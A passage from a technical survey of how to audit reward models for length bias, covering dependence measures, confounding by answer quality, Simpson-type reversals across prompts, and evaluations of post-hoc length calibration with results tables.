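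In a finite sample, the distance correlation is almost always above zero, even for independent data. Székely and colleagues therefore use a permutation test, which shuffles the scores among the responses a few hundred times, recomputes the statistic each time and checks whether the original value is unusually large. In their simulations, this test was better than rank-based tests at finding relationships that rise and then fall. Simple shuffling assumes independent responses, so including several answers to the same prompt can cause false positives. Computation grows with the square of the sample size, and for 100,000 responses each matrix has 10 billion entries.

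Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, proposed a close relative, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It uses similarities instead of distances. A kernel $k$ measures how similar two values are, for example

$$k(a, a') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-a')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical values and close to 0 for distant ones. The criterion centres the two matrices of similarities, one for length and one for score, and averages the products of their entries. With Gaussian kernels like this one, it is zero in the population only under independence. With the kernel $k(a,a') = aa'$ for both quantities, it is just the squared covariance and misses everything that Pearson's correlation misses.

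The test may miss a real dependence in a sample of ordinary size if the width $\sigma$ is poorly chosen. If $\sigma$ is 10,000 words, answers of a few hundred words all look nearly identical, and if it is one word, each answer resembles almost none of the others. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues give a significance test in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, and its computation also grows with the square of the sample size. It works on text too, which could help with attributes such as tone that are hard to express as a number.

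Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two groups, for instance the scores of short answers and the scores of long ones. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in means between the groups that any function from a chosen class of smooth functions can produce. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent scores from one group, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other, then

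$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')].$$

With a Gaussian kernel, a population value of zero means the two groups have the same distribution of scores. A polynomial kernel of degree two is weaker because it cannot distinguish distributions that share a mean and a variance. Some debiasing methods also use this measure as a training penalty.

An auditor has to divide the answers into groups first, and a bad division can hide the dependence completely. In the example with the squared deviations, the answers below average length score −4 and −1, and so do those above it, so the discrepancy between the two groups is zero with any kernel.

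Mutual information measures how much knowing the length of an answer reduces uncertainty about its score:

$$I(A;S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(a,s)}{p(a)\,p(s)}\right].$$

Mutual information is measured in bits and is zero only under independence. Estimating it requires the joint distribution of score and length, and the usual method of sorting responses into cells is biased upwards. With ten bins each for score and length and 1,000 independent responses, the expected estimate is about 0.06 bits even if the true value is zero. Two normal variables with a correlation of 0.28 have about that much mutual information. *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues, 2005) offers a kernel-based alternative that is also zero only under independence, but it depends on the choice of kernel.

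The measures give the following population values for the two examples, using Gaussian kernels with a width of 1.

| Measure | Score is minus the squared deviation | Long answers score +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score by length | Varies from −4 to 0 | 0 at both lengths |
| Distance correlation | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| HSIC | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| MMD, shorter against longer answers | 0 | 0.60 |
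| Mutual information | 1.52 bits | 1 bit |

No test is guaranteed to find every dependence in a sample of fixed size. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues show this for comparisons of two groups. They draw $m^2$ values from a distribution and build a second distribution from only those values, each equally likely. The two distributions differ, but more than half the time a sample of $m$ from the second contains no repeats and looks exactly like a sample from the first. An audit that finds no dependence is therefore more informative if the auditor also adds a known bias to the scores, such as a bonus of 0.2 standard deviations for answers of medium length, and reports how often the test detects it.

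### Independence without invariance

Even a perfect test of independence on unlimited data would not show that a reward model ignores an attribute such as length. Suppose a reward model scores every response 0 or 1, and half of the responses answer coding questions while the other half are casual chat. The model scores long coding answers 1 and short ones 0, and does the reverse for chat. If length is unrelated to the type of prompt, half of the long responses and half of the short ones score 1. Score and length are then independent, and every dependence measure above is zero, even though switching any response between long and short changes its score.

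A model that gives half of the responses a 1 and the other half a 0, whatever their length, would produce the same audit data. So would any mixture of the two models. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to score each response at both lengths.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses a construction of this kind to prove that no set of independence conditions, including independence given quality, puts any lower bound on the share of cases in which the output would stay the same if the attribute changed. This holds even for binary outputs, so independence does not establish even approximate invariance. The paper also shows that, when all variables are discrete, exactly invariant models make up a vanishing fraction of those that satisfy the conditions. This second result matters less in practice, because developers can tolerate small deviations from invariance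 and training does not pick models at random.

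## When better answers really are longer: confounding by quality

In the last examples, length was unrelated to answer quality. In real data the two are often related, and a reward model can then penalize length even though reward and length have zero correlation. A short calculation gives the size of that penalty.

### The penalty behind a zero

Let $Q$ be the quality of a response and $A$ its length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. Suppose the score is

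$$S = wQ + bA,$$

where $w$ is the weight on quality and $b$ is what one standard deviation of length adds at equal quality. The model ignores length if $b = 0$. The covariance of score and length is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S, A) = w\operatorname{Cov}(Q, A) + b\operatorname{Var}(A) = wr + b,$$

so the correlation is zero exactly when $b = -wr$. With $w = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, three models compare as follows.

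| Weight on length, $b$ | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with quality |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The model that ignores length has a correlation of 0.3 between reward and length. The model with zero correlation subtracts 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length when quality is equal. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and two equally good answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the optimal policy raises the odds of the shorter one by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. This penalty is hard to detect from accuracy, since the penalising model's scores still have a correlation of 0.95 with quality.

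If average quality rises linearly with length, answers of length $A$ have an average quality of $0.3A$, so the decorrelated score $Q - 0.3A$ measures how much better an answer is than the average answer of its length. For example, a complete list of a drug's side effects might be two standard deviations longer than a partial list and 0.5 points better. Answers that much longer are typically 0.6 points better, so the complete list scores 0.1 points lower than the partial one.

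The sign can also flip. If wrong answers tend to ramble, $r$ is negative, and zero correlation requires a bonus for length.

A correlation of 0.3 between quality and length is plausible. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the better of two answers is also the longer one with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, which is 60% for $r = 0.3$. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that raters had chosen the longer answer in 59.78% of the paper's OpenAssistant evaluation pairs. But some of that figure must come from the raters' taste for length, and how much can't be determined from preference data alone. An auditor who finds zero correlation between reward and length therefore doesn't know how large a length penalty it implies.

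Length penalties do occur in practice, as Fein and colleagues observed on correct mathematics answers, though probably not because of decorrelation.

### Faithfulness, and a loss that breaks it

Researchers who infer causes from correlations usually assume that effects do not cancel like this. They call the assumption faithfulness, and Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums it up as "no causation without correlation".

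*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) recounts the standard counterexample, which dates from 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes thrombosis too. If the two effects balance, women who take the pill get thrombosis no more often than women who don't, even though the pill causes it. In the linear version in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026), one variable affects a second directly with strength $\alpha_{13}$ and through a third with strength $\alpha_{12}\alpha_{23}$. The covariance between the first two is zero when $\alpha_{13} + \alpha_{23}\alpha_{12} = 0$. This equation has the same form as $b + wr = 0$, although length and quality may be related without length causing quality.

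The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Fawkes and Evans note that violations have measure zero for discrete and Gaussian models, so they would almost never arise if effect strengths were drawn at random. Near-cancellation is more common, and a finite audit cannot distinguish it from exact cancellation. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) says that a stronger assumption, which also rules out near-cancellation, may be "quite restrictive" even with three variables. In the example above, if $b$ were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the correlation would be within 0.05 of zero about 5% of the time. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) still calls path cancellations a "long standing obstacle" for methods that infer causes from data.

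Training with a decorrelation loss adjusts $b$ until $wr + b$ is zero, so the cancellation is not a coincidence. Kennaway describes something similar in control systems such as thermostats. A heater warms a room, but a good thermostat keeps the temperature so steady that the heater's output hardly correlates with it. In one of Kennaway's simulations, a controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the quantity it controlled and −0.999 with the outside disturbance, which it did not affect. Collecting more data or changing the system's parameters slightly would not restore the missing correlation.

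The comparison with a thermostat holds only during training. The weights are fixed afterward, so the cancellation fails on data with a different $r$. With $b = -0.3$, the correlation between reward and length would be 0.23 where $r = 0.5$, and −0.29 where length and quality are unrelated. An auditor could detect the length penalty with a set of responses in which long answers are no better than short ones, but building that set requires a measure of quality.

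### Adjusting for noisy quality labels

With such a measure, an auditor could also adjust for quality directly by regressing the score on length and quality together. If the quality labels are perfect, the coefficient on length is $b$, whatever $r$ is. Real labels contain errors. Let the label be $L = Q + E$, where the error $E$ has variance $v$ and is unrelated to quality and length. The regression coefficient on length is

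$$\beta_A = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S,A)\operatorname{Var}(L) - \operatorname{Cov}(S,L)\operatorname{Cov}(A,L)}{\operatorname{Var}(A)\operatorname{Var}(L) - \operatorname{Cov}(A,L)^2}.$$

Take a model that ignores length, with $S = Q$ and $r = 0.3$, and let the label carry as much error as signal, so that $v = 1$. Then $\operatorname{Var}(L) = 2$, $\operatorname{Cov}(S,L) = 1$, and both covariances with length are 0.3:

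$$\beta_A = \frac{0.3 \times 2 - 1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 2 - 0.3^2} = \frac{0.3}{1.91} \approx 0.16.$$

Adjustment has removed only about half of the spurious length effect. For any weights, the same calculation gives

$$\beta_A = b + \frac{wrv}{1 + v - r^2}.$$

Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, prove a more general formula. The bias in it grows with the effect of the hidden variable, with the error in its proxy, and with the strength of the link between the proxy and the variable under study. Noisy labels can mislead in either direction:

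| True $b$ | Slope without adjustment | Adjusted, perfect labels | Adjusted, noisy labels ($v = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.14 |
| −0.16 | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

More data does not help, because a noisy measurement of a confounder leaves part of the confounding in place at any sample size (Pearl 2012, *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*). With 1,000 independent responses, the 95% interval for the model that ignores length runs from about 0.11 to 0.20, so an auditor would be confident that the model has a length bias when it has none.

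*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. In the simulated data for 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. It fell to −0.02 after they controlled for recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 after they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt. In 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a significant correlation 92% of the time.

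If two raters label each response and their errors are independent, the correlation between their labels is $1/(1+v)$. An auditor can use this correlation to estimate the error variance and correct for it. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which make this correction, though the corrected estimate is less precise.

The correction assumes that label errors are unrelated to length, which is false if raters like long answers. Suppose their labels are $Q + 0.3A$ with no random error, and a reward model scores answers the same way. The labels then predict the scores perfectly, so the adjusted length coefficient is zero and the biased model passes. If the labels are instead $Q + 0.5A$ plus random error with a variance of 1, a model that ignores length has a coefficient of −0.08 and appears to penalise length. Checking mathematics answers against known solutions largely avoids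 both mistakes, but it measures only correctness, which is one part of quality.

### Comparing equally good answers

Regression also assumes that the effects are linear. Testing whether score and length are independent among equally good answers would avoid that assumption, but *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no general test of this kind works when quality is continuous. If a test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which score and length are independent given quality, it also detects any actual dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Roughly, no two responses have exactly the same quality, so a sufficiently irregular relationship of score and length to quality can look like a direct link between them. Tests that don't condition on quality avoid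 this problem because shuffling the scores always gives a valid comparison.

The theorem doesn't apply to labels with only a few values, because the auditor can run an ordinary test at each value. But quality still varies among answers with the same label. If a pass/fail label splits normally distributed quality at its average, the reward from the model that ignores length still has a correlation of 0.19 with length within both the passes and the failures.

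Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure is a partial remedy. The auditor uses any flexible regression method to predict score from quality and length from quality, then tests whether the two sets of errors are correlated. The test is valid if both regressions are accurate enough, so the auditor needs some knowledge of how quality relates to score and length. Like Pearson's correlation, the test can miss a preference for medium-length answers.

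Conditioning on the wrong variable creates new correlations. Suppose half of all responses are good and half are long, independently of each other, and raters approve any response that is good, long or both. Every short response they approve is good, but only half of the long ones are. If a reward model scores only quality, its scores therefore have a correlation of −0.5 with length among approved responses, although the correlation over all responses is zero.

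Epidemiologists call a variable with two causes, like approval here, a collider. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes colliders, which cause bias when researchers condition on them, from confounders, which cause bias when researchers don't. Filtering the data has the same effect as conditioning. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue that medical researchers underestimate how much selection into a study can distort associations. Auditing only the responses that raters preferred, or only the winners of best-of-n selection, can distort associations in the same way.

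### Which independence an invariant model must show

Whether to condition on the label at all depends on how the data came about. Veitch and colleagues split a text into a part that the attribute does not influence and parts that it does. An invariant predictor can use only the part that the attribute does not influence. From this they derive a condition for each causal structure:

| How the data arose | Example | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
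|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | A critic writes a review to explain a star rating; the attribute is the film's genre | Independence given the label |
| The text shapes the label, and a common cause links label and attribute | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; book reviews are more positive and also get more votes | Independence |
| The text shapes the label, and selection links label and attribute | The dataset includes only reviews that passed a filter related to both sentiment and votes | Independence given the label, if the association is purely spurious |

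An association between an attribute and a label is purely spurious if the parts of the text that the attribute influences add no information about the label beyond what the attribute and the rest of the text already provide.

Training models to meet these conditions does not guarantee invariance, but it helped in practice. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews according to a hidden coin flip correlated with the star rating, then trained classifiers to predict the rating, with a penalty on maximum mean discrepancy. Reversing the coin flip changed 1.4% of predictions when the penalty applied separately to each rating, as the theory recommends. The best result with the unconditional penalty was 2.8%, with much lower accuracy. On natural reviews, the wrong penalty made a model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did.

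Raters read a response before they judge it, so the text shapes the label in reward modeling. This seems to call for plain independence. However, the derivation assumes that the part of the text that the attribute does not influence is also statistically independent of the attribute, and quality often violates this assumption. Knowledgeable writers may give answers that are both better and longer, and a score equal to quality is then invariant to length but correlated with it. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and call their procedure "overly conservative" in such cases because it discards more information than it needs to, such as the 0.3 points per standard deviation in the linear example.

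Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule. An invariant score must be independent of the attribute given any valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables that makes it possible to estimate the attribute's effect from observational data by controlling for them. Here, the knowledge of the answer's author would be such a set, but nobody recorded it.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives an example of the same gap between correlation and effect. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" would leave the sentiment unchanged. But if "was" and "wasn't" are equally common before "great" and before "disappointing", neither the verb nor the adjective predicts sentiment by itself, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can show which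 correlations are a threat.

Sometimes the attribute also changes the text in ways that matter. In an example from Veitch and colleagues, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers more. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features that affect the label are more common in language tasks than purely spurious ones. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail, even if that detail would be useful in every setting. For length, the way to avoid this loss is to ask what happens when the wording gets longer but the content stays the same.

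### The causal reward model

Wang and colleagues applied this theory to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. They sort responses into bins by length or another attribute, then add a term to the Bradley–Terry loss that penalizes differences in the distribution of rewards between bins. They again measure these differences with maximum mean discrepancy. The unconditional version compares all responses, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected only with rejected.

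Wang and colleagues' clearest result concerns the phrase "Yes, you are right." In each prompt, a user suggested an answer and expressed doubt about it. They put the phrase at the start of the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected response 20% of the time. They then trained policies with each reward model, sampled 50 responses per test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

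| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The theory can explain this order. Wang and colleagues added the phrase according to whether a response was the chosen one, so here the label affected the text. A model that gave every chosen response 1 point and every rejected response 0, regardless of the phrase, would average 0.8 for responses with the phrase and 0.2 for those without. It would incur the unconditional penalty but not the conditional one. The result is weaker evidence about flattery in general, because the answer the user suggested was always correct and agreeing with it was therefore not a mistake.

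In real preference data, raters may choose a response partly for its length, which makes the choice a collider. The conditional penalty could then favour a model with a length bias over one without it.

In Wang and colleagues' other experiments, no method was consistently best. They altered three sets of reviews so that all positive reviews mentioned a particular concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty nearly eliminated the bias and raised accuracy to between 97% and 99%. On film reviews it also reduced the bias, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the concept averaged 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary model and 88% for the unconditional penalty. With only two classes, 58% is not far above chance. In tests of demographic discrimination, the average score (lower is better) was 0.121 for the ordinary model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058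 with the unconditional one.

For length, both versions achieved higher win rates than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger regularisation also moved shorter responses up the ranking. Wang and colleagues interpret this as reduced bias, but it could equally be overcorrection, because a model with $b = -wr$ would also rank shorter responses higher.

### When length should count

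For some prompts, even invariance is the wrong goal. A 400-word answer to a request for "100 words or less" is worse because of its length, so length is not a nuisance attribute there. Cai and colleagues therefore object to forcibly separating quality from length.

They found that ordinary reward models were sensitive to length but did not use it sensibly. The models picked the same response in more than 85% of cases when an empty or random prompt replaced the real one. When two responses had suitable content but only one met a length limit, the models picked the right one about half the time. Training directly on prompts with length limits quickly fixed this, but accuracy on content rose at first and then fell.

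Cai and colleagues' alternative, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, compares two prompts for the same response. If the chosen response has 180 words, they might add "150 words or less" to the prompt and train the model to score the response lower with the limit than without it. For the rejected response, they add a limit that it satisfies and train the model to score it higher with the limit. The two training terms are

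$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x_1, y_c)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad -\log\sigma\big(r(x_2, y_r) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $x_1$ is the prompt with the broken limit and $x_2$ the prompt with the satisfied one. Since the response is identical on both sides, differences in its quality cannot confound the comparison. The per-prompt constant $f(x)$ no longer cancels either, so these pairs fix the level of the scores for a prompt relative to its variants. Cai and colleagues report less length bias as well as better compliance with limits, although the loss does not directly require invariance on prompts without a limit.

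Bu and colleagues go further and argue that length matters for many prompts that never mention it. People who write "Explain to me like I'm five" typically want a long answer, they say, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a short one. Their method, ALBM, has a quality head and a length head like ODIN's, but keeps both and adds a third head that sets the weight on length for each prompt:

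$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r^L(x,y).$$

On WebGPT, ALBM's accuracy was 63.2%, slightly above the ordinary model's and well above ODIN's. Its policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary model's policy and lost 28%. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, however, ALBM was less accurate than the ordinary model (63.3% against 64.5%).

The argument for adaptive weights is weaker than the argument from explicit limits. Someone who asks for a simple explanation wants the steps and examples that make an answer long, and an invariant reward model can reward those directly. The weight $g(x)$ is also learned from the same raters' choices as the rest of the model, so it can pick up their habits along with real needs. Bu and colleagues' test data have this problem too, because a comparison counts as "length-sensitive" whenever raters chose the longer response.

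A developer might still want $b$ to be slightly negative, since padding wastes readers' time. But the size of the deduction should depend on what that time is worth. Decorrelation instead sets $b$ to $-wr$, which depends on how length and quality happen to be related in the training data.

ALBM also shows that the coefficient reveals little about a model's use of length. ALBM adds a length reward by design, yet its scores had a correlation of −0.02 with length on WebGPT, even closer to zero than ODIN's.

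## Pooled and within-prompt correlations: reversals of the Simpson type

Quality labels are expensive and noisy, but an auditor always knows which prompt each response answers. If the auditor ignores this information and pools the responses, the correlation between reward and length can be zero even if the reward model has the same length bias on every prompt. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox.

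Edward Simpson described this type of reversal in 1951, though Karl Pearson and George Yule had pointed it out around 1900, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simpson's Paradox*. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, reproduce Simpson's example, an imaginary trial with 52 patients. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died, so the treatment seems to do nothing. Yet treated patients died less often than untreated patients among both men (38% against 43%) and women (56% against 60%). The benefit disappears from the totals because women were more likely than men both to die and to get the treatment.

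In a stronger form of the paradox, the association changes sign. Nickerson and Brown cite a study of kidney stones in which a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of cases and open surgery in 78%. Open surgery did better on both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%), but surgeons had used it mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat.

Mixing groups can also create an association that is absent within each group. In an example from Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, a disease kills 30% of the men and 60% of the women in a hospital, and doctors try a new treatment on 80% of the men and 40% of the women. With 100 patients of each sex, a treatment that did nothing would appear to help, since 40% of treated patients would die, compared with 52.5% of untreated ones.

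Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (2013) that reversals are most likely when researchers use data about one level, such as a population, to draw conclusions about another, such as its subgroups. An auditor does this when using a pooled correlation to judge how a reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt.

### The covariance identity

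For score $S$, length $A$ and prompt $X$, the pooled covariance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(S,A \mid X)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid X],\, \mathbb{E}[A \mid X]\big).$$

The first part is the average covariance within prompts, and the second is the covariance of the prompt means. If they have equal size and opposite signs, the pooled correlation is zero. Suppose an audit contains two prompts with two answers each, and count length in hundreds of words:

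| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.5 |
| Easy | 3 | −1.5 |
| Hard | 5 | 1.5 |
| Hard | 7 | −0.5 |

Within each prompt, the covariance between length and score is −1. The easy prompt has a mean length of 2 and a mean score of −0.5, and the hard prompt has means of 6 and 0.5, so the covariance between the prompt means is +1. The two cancel, so the pooled covariance is zero. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are also zero, even though the shorter answer scores 2 points higher in both prompts.

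The covariance of the prompt means depends on the constant included in the scores for each prompt, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine. Adding 2 points to both answers to the hard prompt raises the pooled correlation to 0.50, and subtracting 2 points lowers it to −0.80. The original model and the two shifted versions all predict the same preferences. A reward model in training can therefore satisfy a penalty on the pooled correlation by shifting its scores for whole prompts, without changing how it ranks any two answers to the same prompt. This may partly explain why ODIN's quality head still tended to score longer answers higher.

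The identity can also be written with correlations. If differences between prompts account for a share $k_s$ of the variance in scores and $k_a$ of the variance in length, then

$$\rho = \sqrt{k_s k_a}\;\rho_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-k_s)(1-k_a)}\;\rho_{\text{within}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt means and $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation of the deviations from them. If both shares are 0.8, a within-prompt correlation of −0.3 adds only −0.06 to the pooled figure, and a between-prompt correlation of 0.075 is enough to cancel it.

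Shares this large do occur. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference quality ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the ratings. The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27 and, by the formula above, contributed 0.06 of the pooled value.

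### What selection and training respond to

Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the prompt means do not affect it. Landesberg used the GPT-5 scores to choose among four answers and picked the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The improvement over a random choice was 21% of what perfect selection would have achieved. This was partly due to the weak within-prompt correlation and partly due to ties, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of comparisons.

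Reinforcement learning also depends on differences within prompts, since the per-prompt constant drops out of the optimal policy. Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), remove the constant explicitly by sampling several responses to a prompt and comparing each one's score with the group's average. In the example with two prompts, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by $e^2$, or about 7, on both prompts. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only pooled figures for a reward model that will select among answers to the same prompt.

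### Post-hoc calibration

The difference matters for any correction that someone fits to pooled data. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of all responses in a dataset, and then subtract it. The curve comes from a standard method called locally weighted regression, which has four steps:

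1. For each response, find the third of the dataset that is closest to it in length.
2. Give each of these neighbours the weight $\big(1-(d/d_{\max})^3\big)^3$, where $d$ is its difference in length from the response and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such difference.
3. Fit a straight line to the weighted points and take its value at the response's own length.
4. Repeat the fits several times, with less weight on scores that lie far from the curve.

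The method assumes that the bias changes slowly with length, that the data cover all lengths well, and that the true difference in reward between two responses to a prompt averages zero whatever their lengths. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption fails if, for example, every prompt asks for a concise answer. For such cases they add a constant that controls how much of the curve to subtract.

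On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one is known to be better, calibration raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when applied after a fixed length penalty. The mean absolute Spearman correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. However, the shorter response is better in 60% of RewardBench pairs, and in 90% of pairs in one difficult subset, so almost any shift towards shorter answers helps on this benchmark. The largest average gain came from subtracting 1.4 times the curve, which would normally overcorrect.

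The results for policies are more convincing. Huang and colleagues scored five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts and trained policies to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. They did this with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM.

| Policy and reward model | Length-corrected win rate, original scores | Length-corrected win rate, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% |
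| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% |

The weak point of the method is that its third assumption concerns two responses to the same prompt, while the curve is fitted to all prompts together. Take the lengths from the example above, but suppose that both answers to the easy prompt score 0 and both answers to the hard prompt score 2. This model has no length preference within either prompt, yet the best-fitting straight line through the four points rises by 0.4 per 100 words. Subtracting that line creates a bias, because the shorter answer to each prompt then scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one. With the original scores, the line is flat, so subtracting it would leave the 2-point preference for short answers unchanged.

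### The re-evaluation

Lamparth and colleagues tested the calibration on five reward models: an older DeBERTa-based model, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and three from the Skywork series. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generated 64 responses to each prompt. The researchers fitted the curve on some of the prompts and had each reward model pick the best of the 64 responses on the others, which were 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and 807 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

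On AlpacaEval, the mean absolute pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the correlations within prompts, averaged over prompts.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Allen 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
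| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

The four recent models all ended with negative correlations on AlpacaEval, three of them larger in magnitude than before. On GSM8K, all five models ended with positive correlations, which grew in magnitude for the four recent models. Only the DeBERTa model, which started with the strongest bias, had correlations that moved closer to zero on both datasets.

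The prompt means can probably explain both directions. If AlpacaEval prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the pooled curve rises with length even where the reward model has little length preference within prompts, and subtracting the curve penalises length. In mathematics, harder problems need longer solutions and a small model gets more of them wrong, so the pooled curve falls with length and subtracting it rewards length.

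The changes are large enough to affect selection. If score and length are roughly normally distributed within a prompt, the best of 64 responses scores about 2.35 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of −0.228, the chosen response is about half a standard deviation shorter than average. Before calibration, the same model would have chosen a response about a fifth of a standard deviation longer than average.

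The quality of the chosen answers changed less consistently. The win rates below are corrected for length and compare each calibrated model's choices with its choices before calibration, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy, before | GSM8K accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% |
| Allen 8B | 48.7% | 71.5% | 67.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
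| Skywork Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |

On AlpacaEval, two models improved significantly, two got significantly worse and one hardly changed. On GSM8K, the Allen model lost 3.6 points, or about 29 problems, while the smallest Skywork model gained 0.4 points, or about three problems.

Most of these effects are small, and the within-prompt correlation does not predict them well either. The smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest preference for short answers on AlpacaEval, yet its win rate improved the most. This may be because quality also confounds the correlation within prompts. If a small language model's long answers tend to ramble, a good reward model should score them lower. Lamparth and colleagues also caution that the length-corrected win rate responds to changes in length, and they tested the calibration at only one setting,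 with answers from one language model.

The policies in the original study improved a lot, even though they also learned from comparisons within prompts. Huang and colleagues had identified both of their reward models as strongly biased towards length. In such models, reward probably rises with length both in the pooled data and within prompts, so subtracting a rising curve helps. The recent models had little within-prompt bias left to remove.

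A simple remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean from its scores and lengths before fitting the correction, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend for linear corrections. They also estimated a length direction from answers to the same prompt and removed it from the model's internal state, which brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models on AlpacaEval.

### Slopes that differ between groups of prompts

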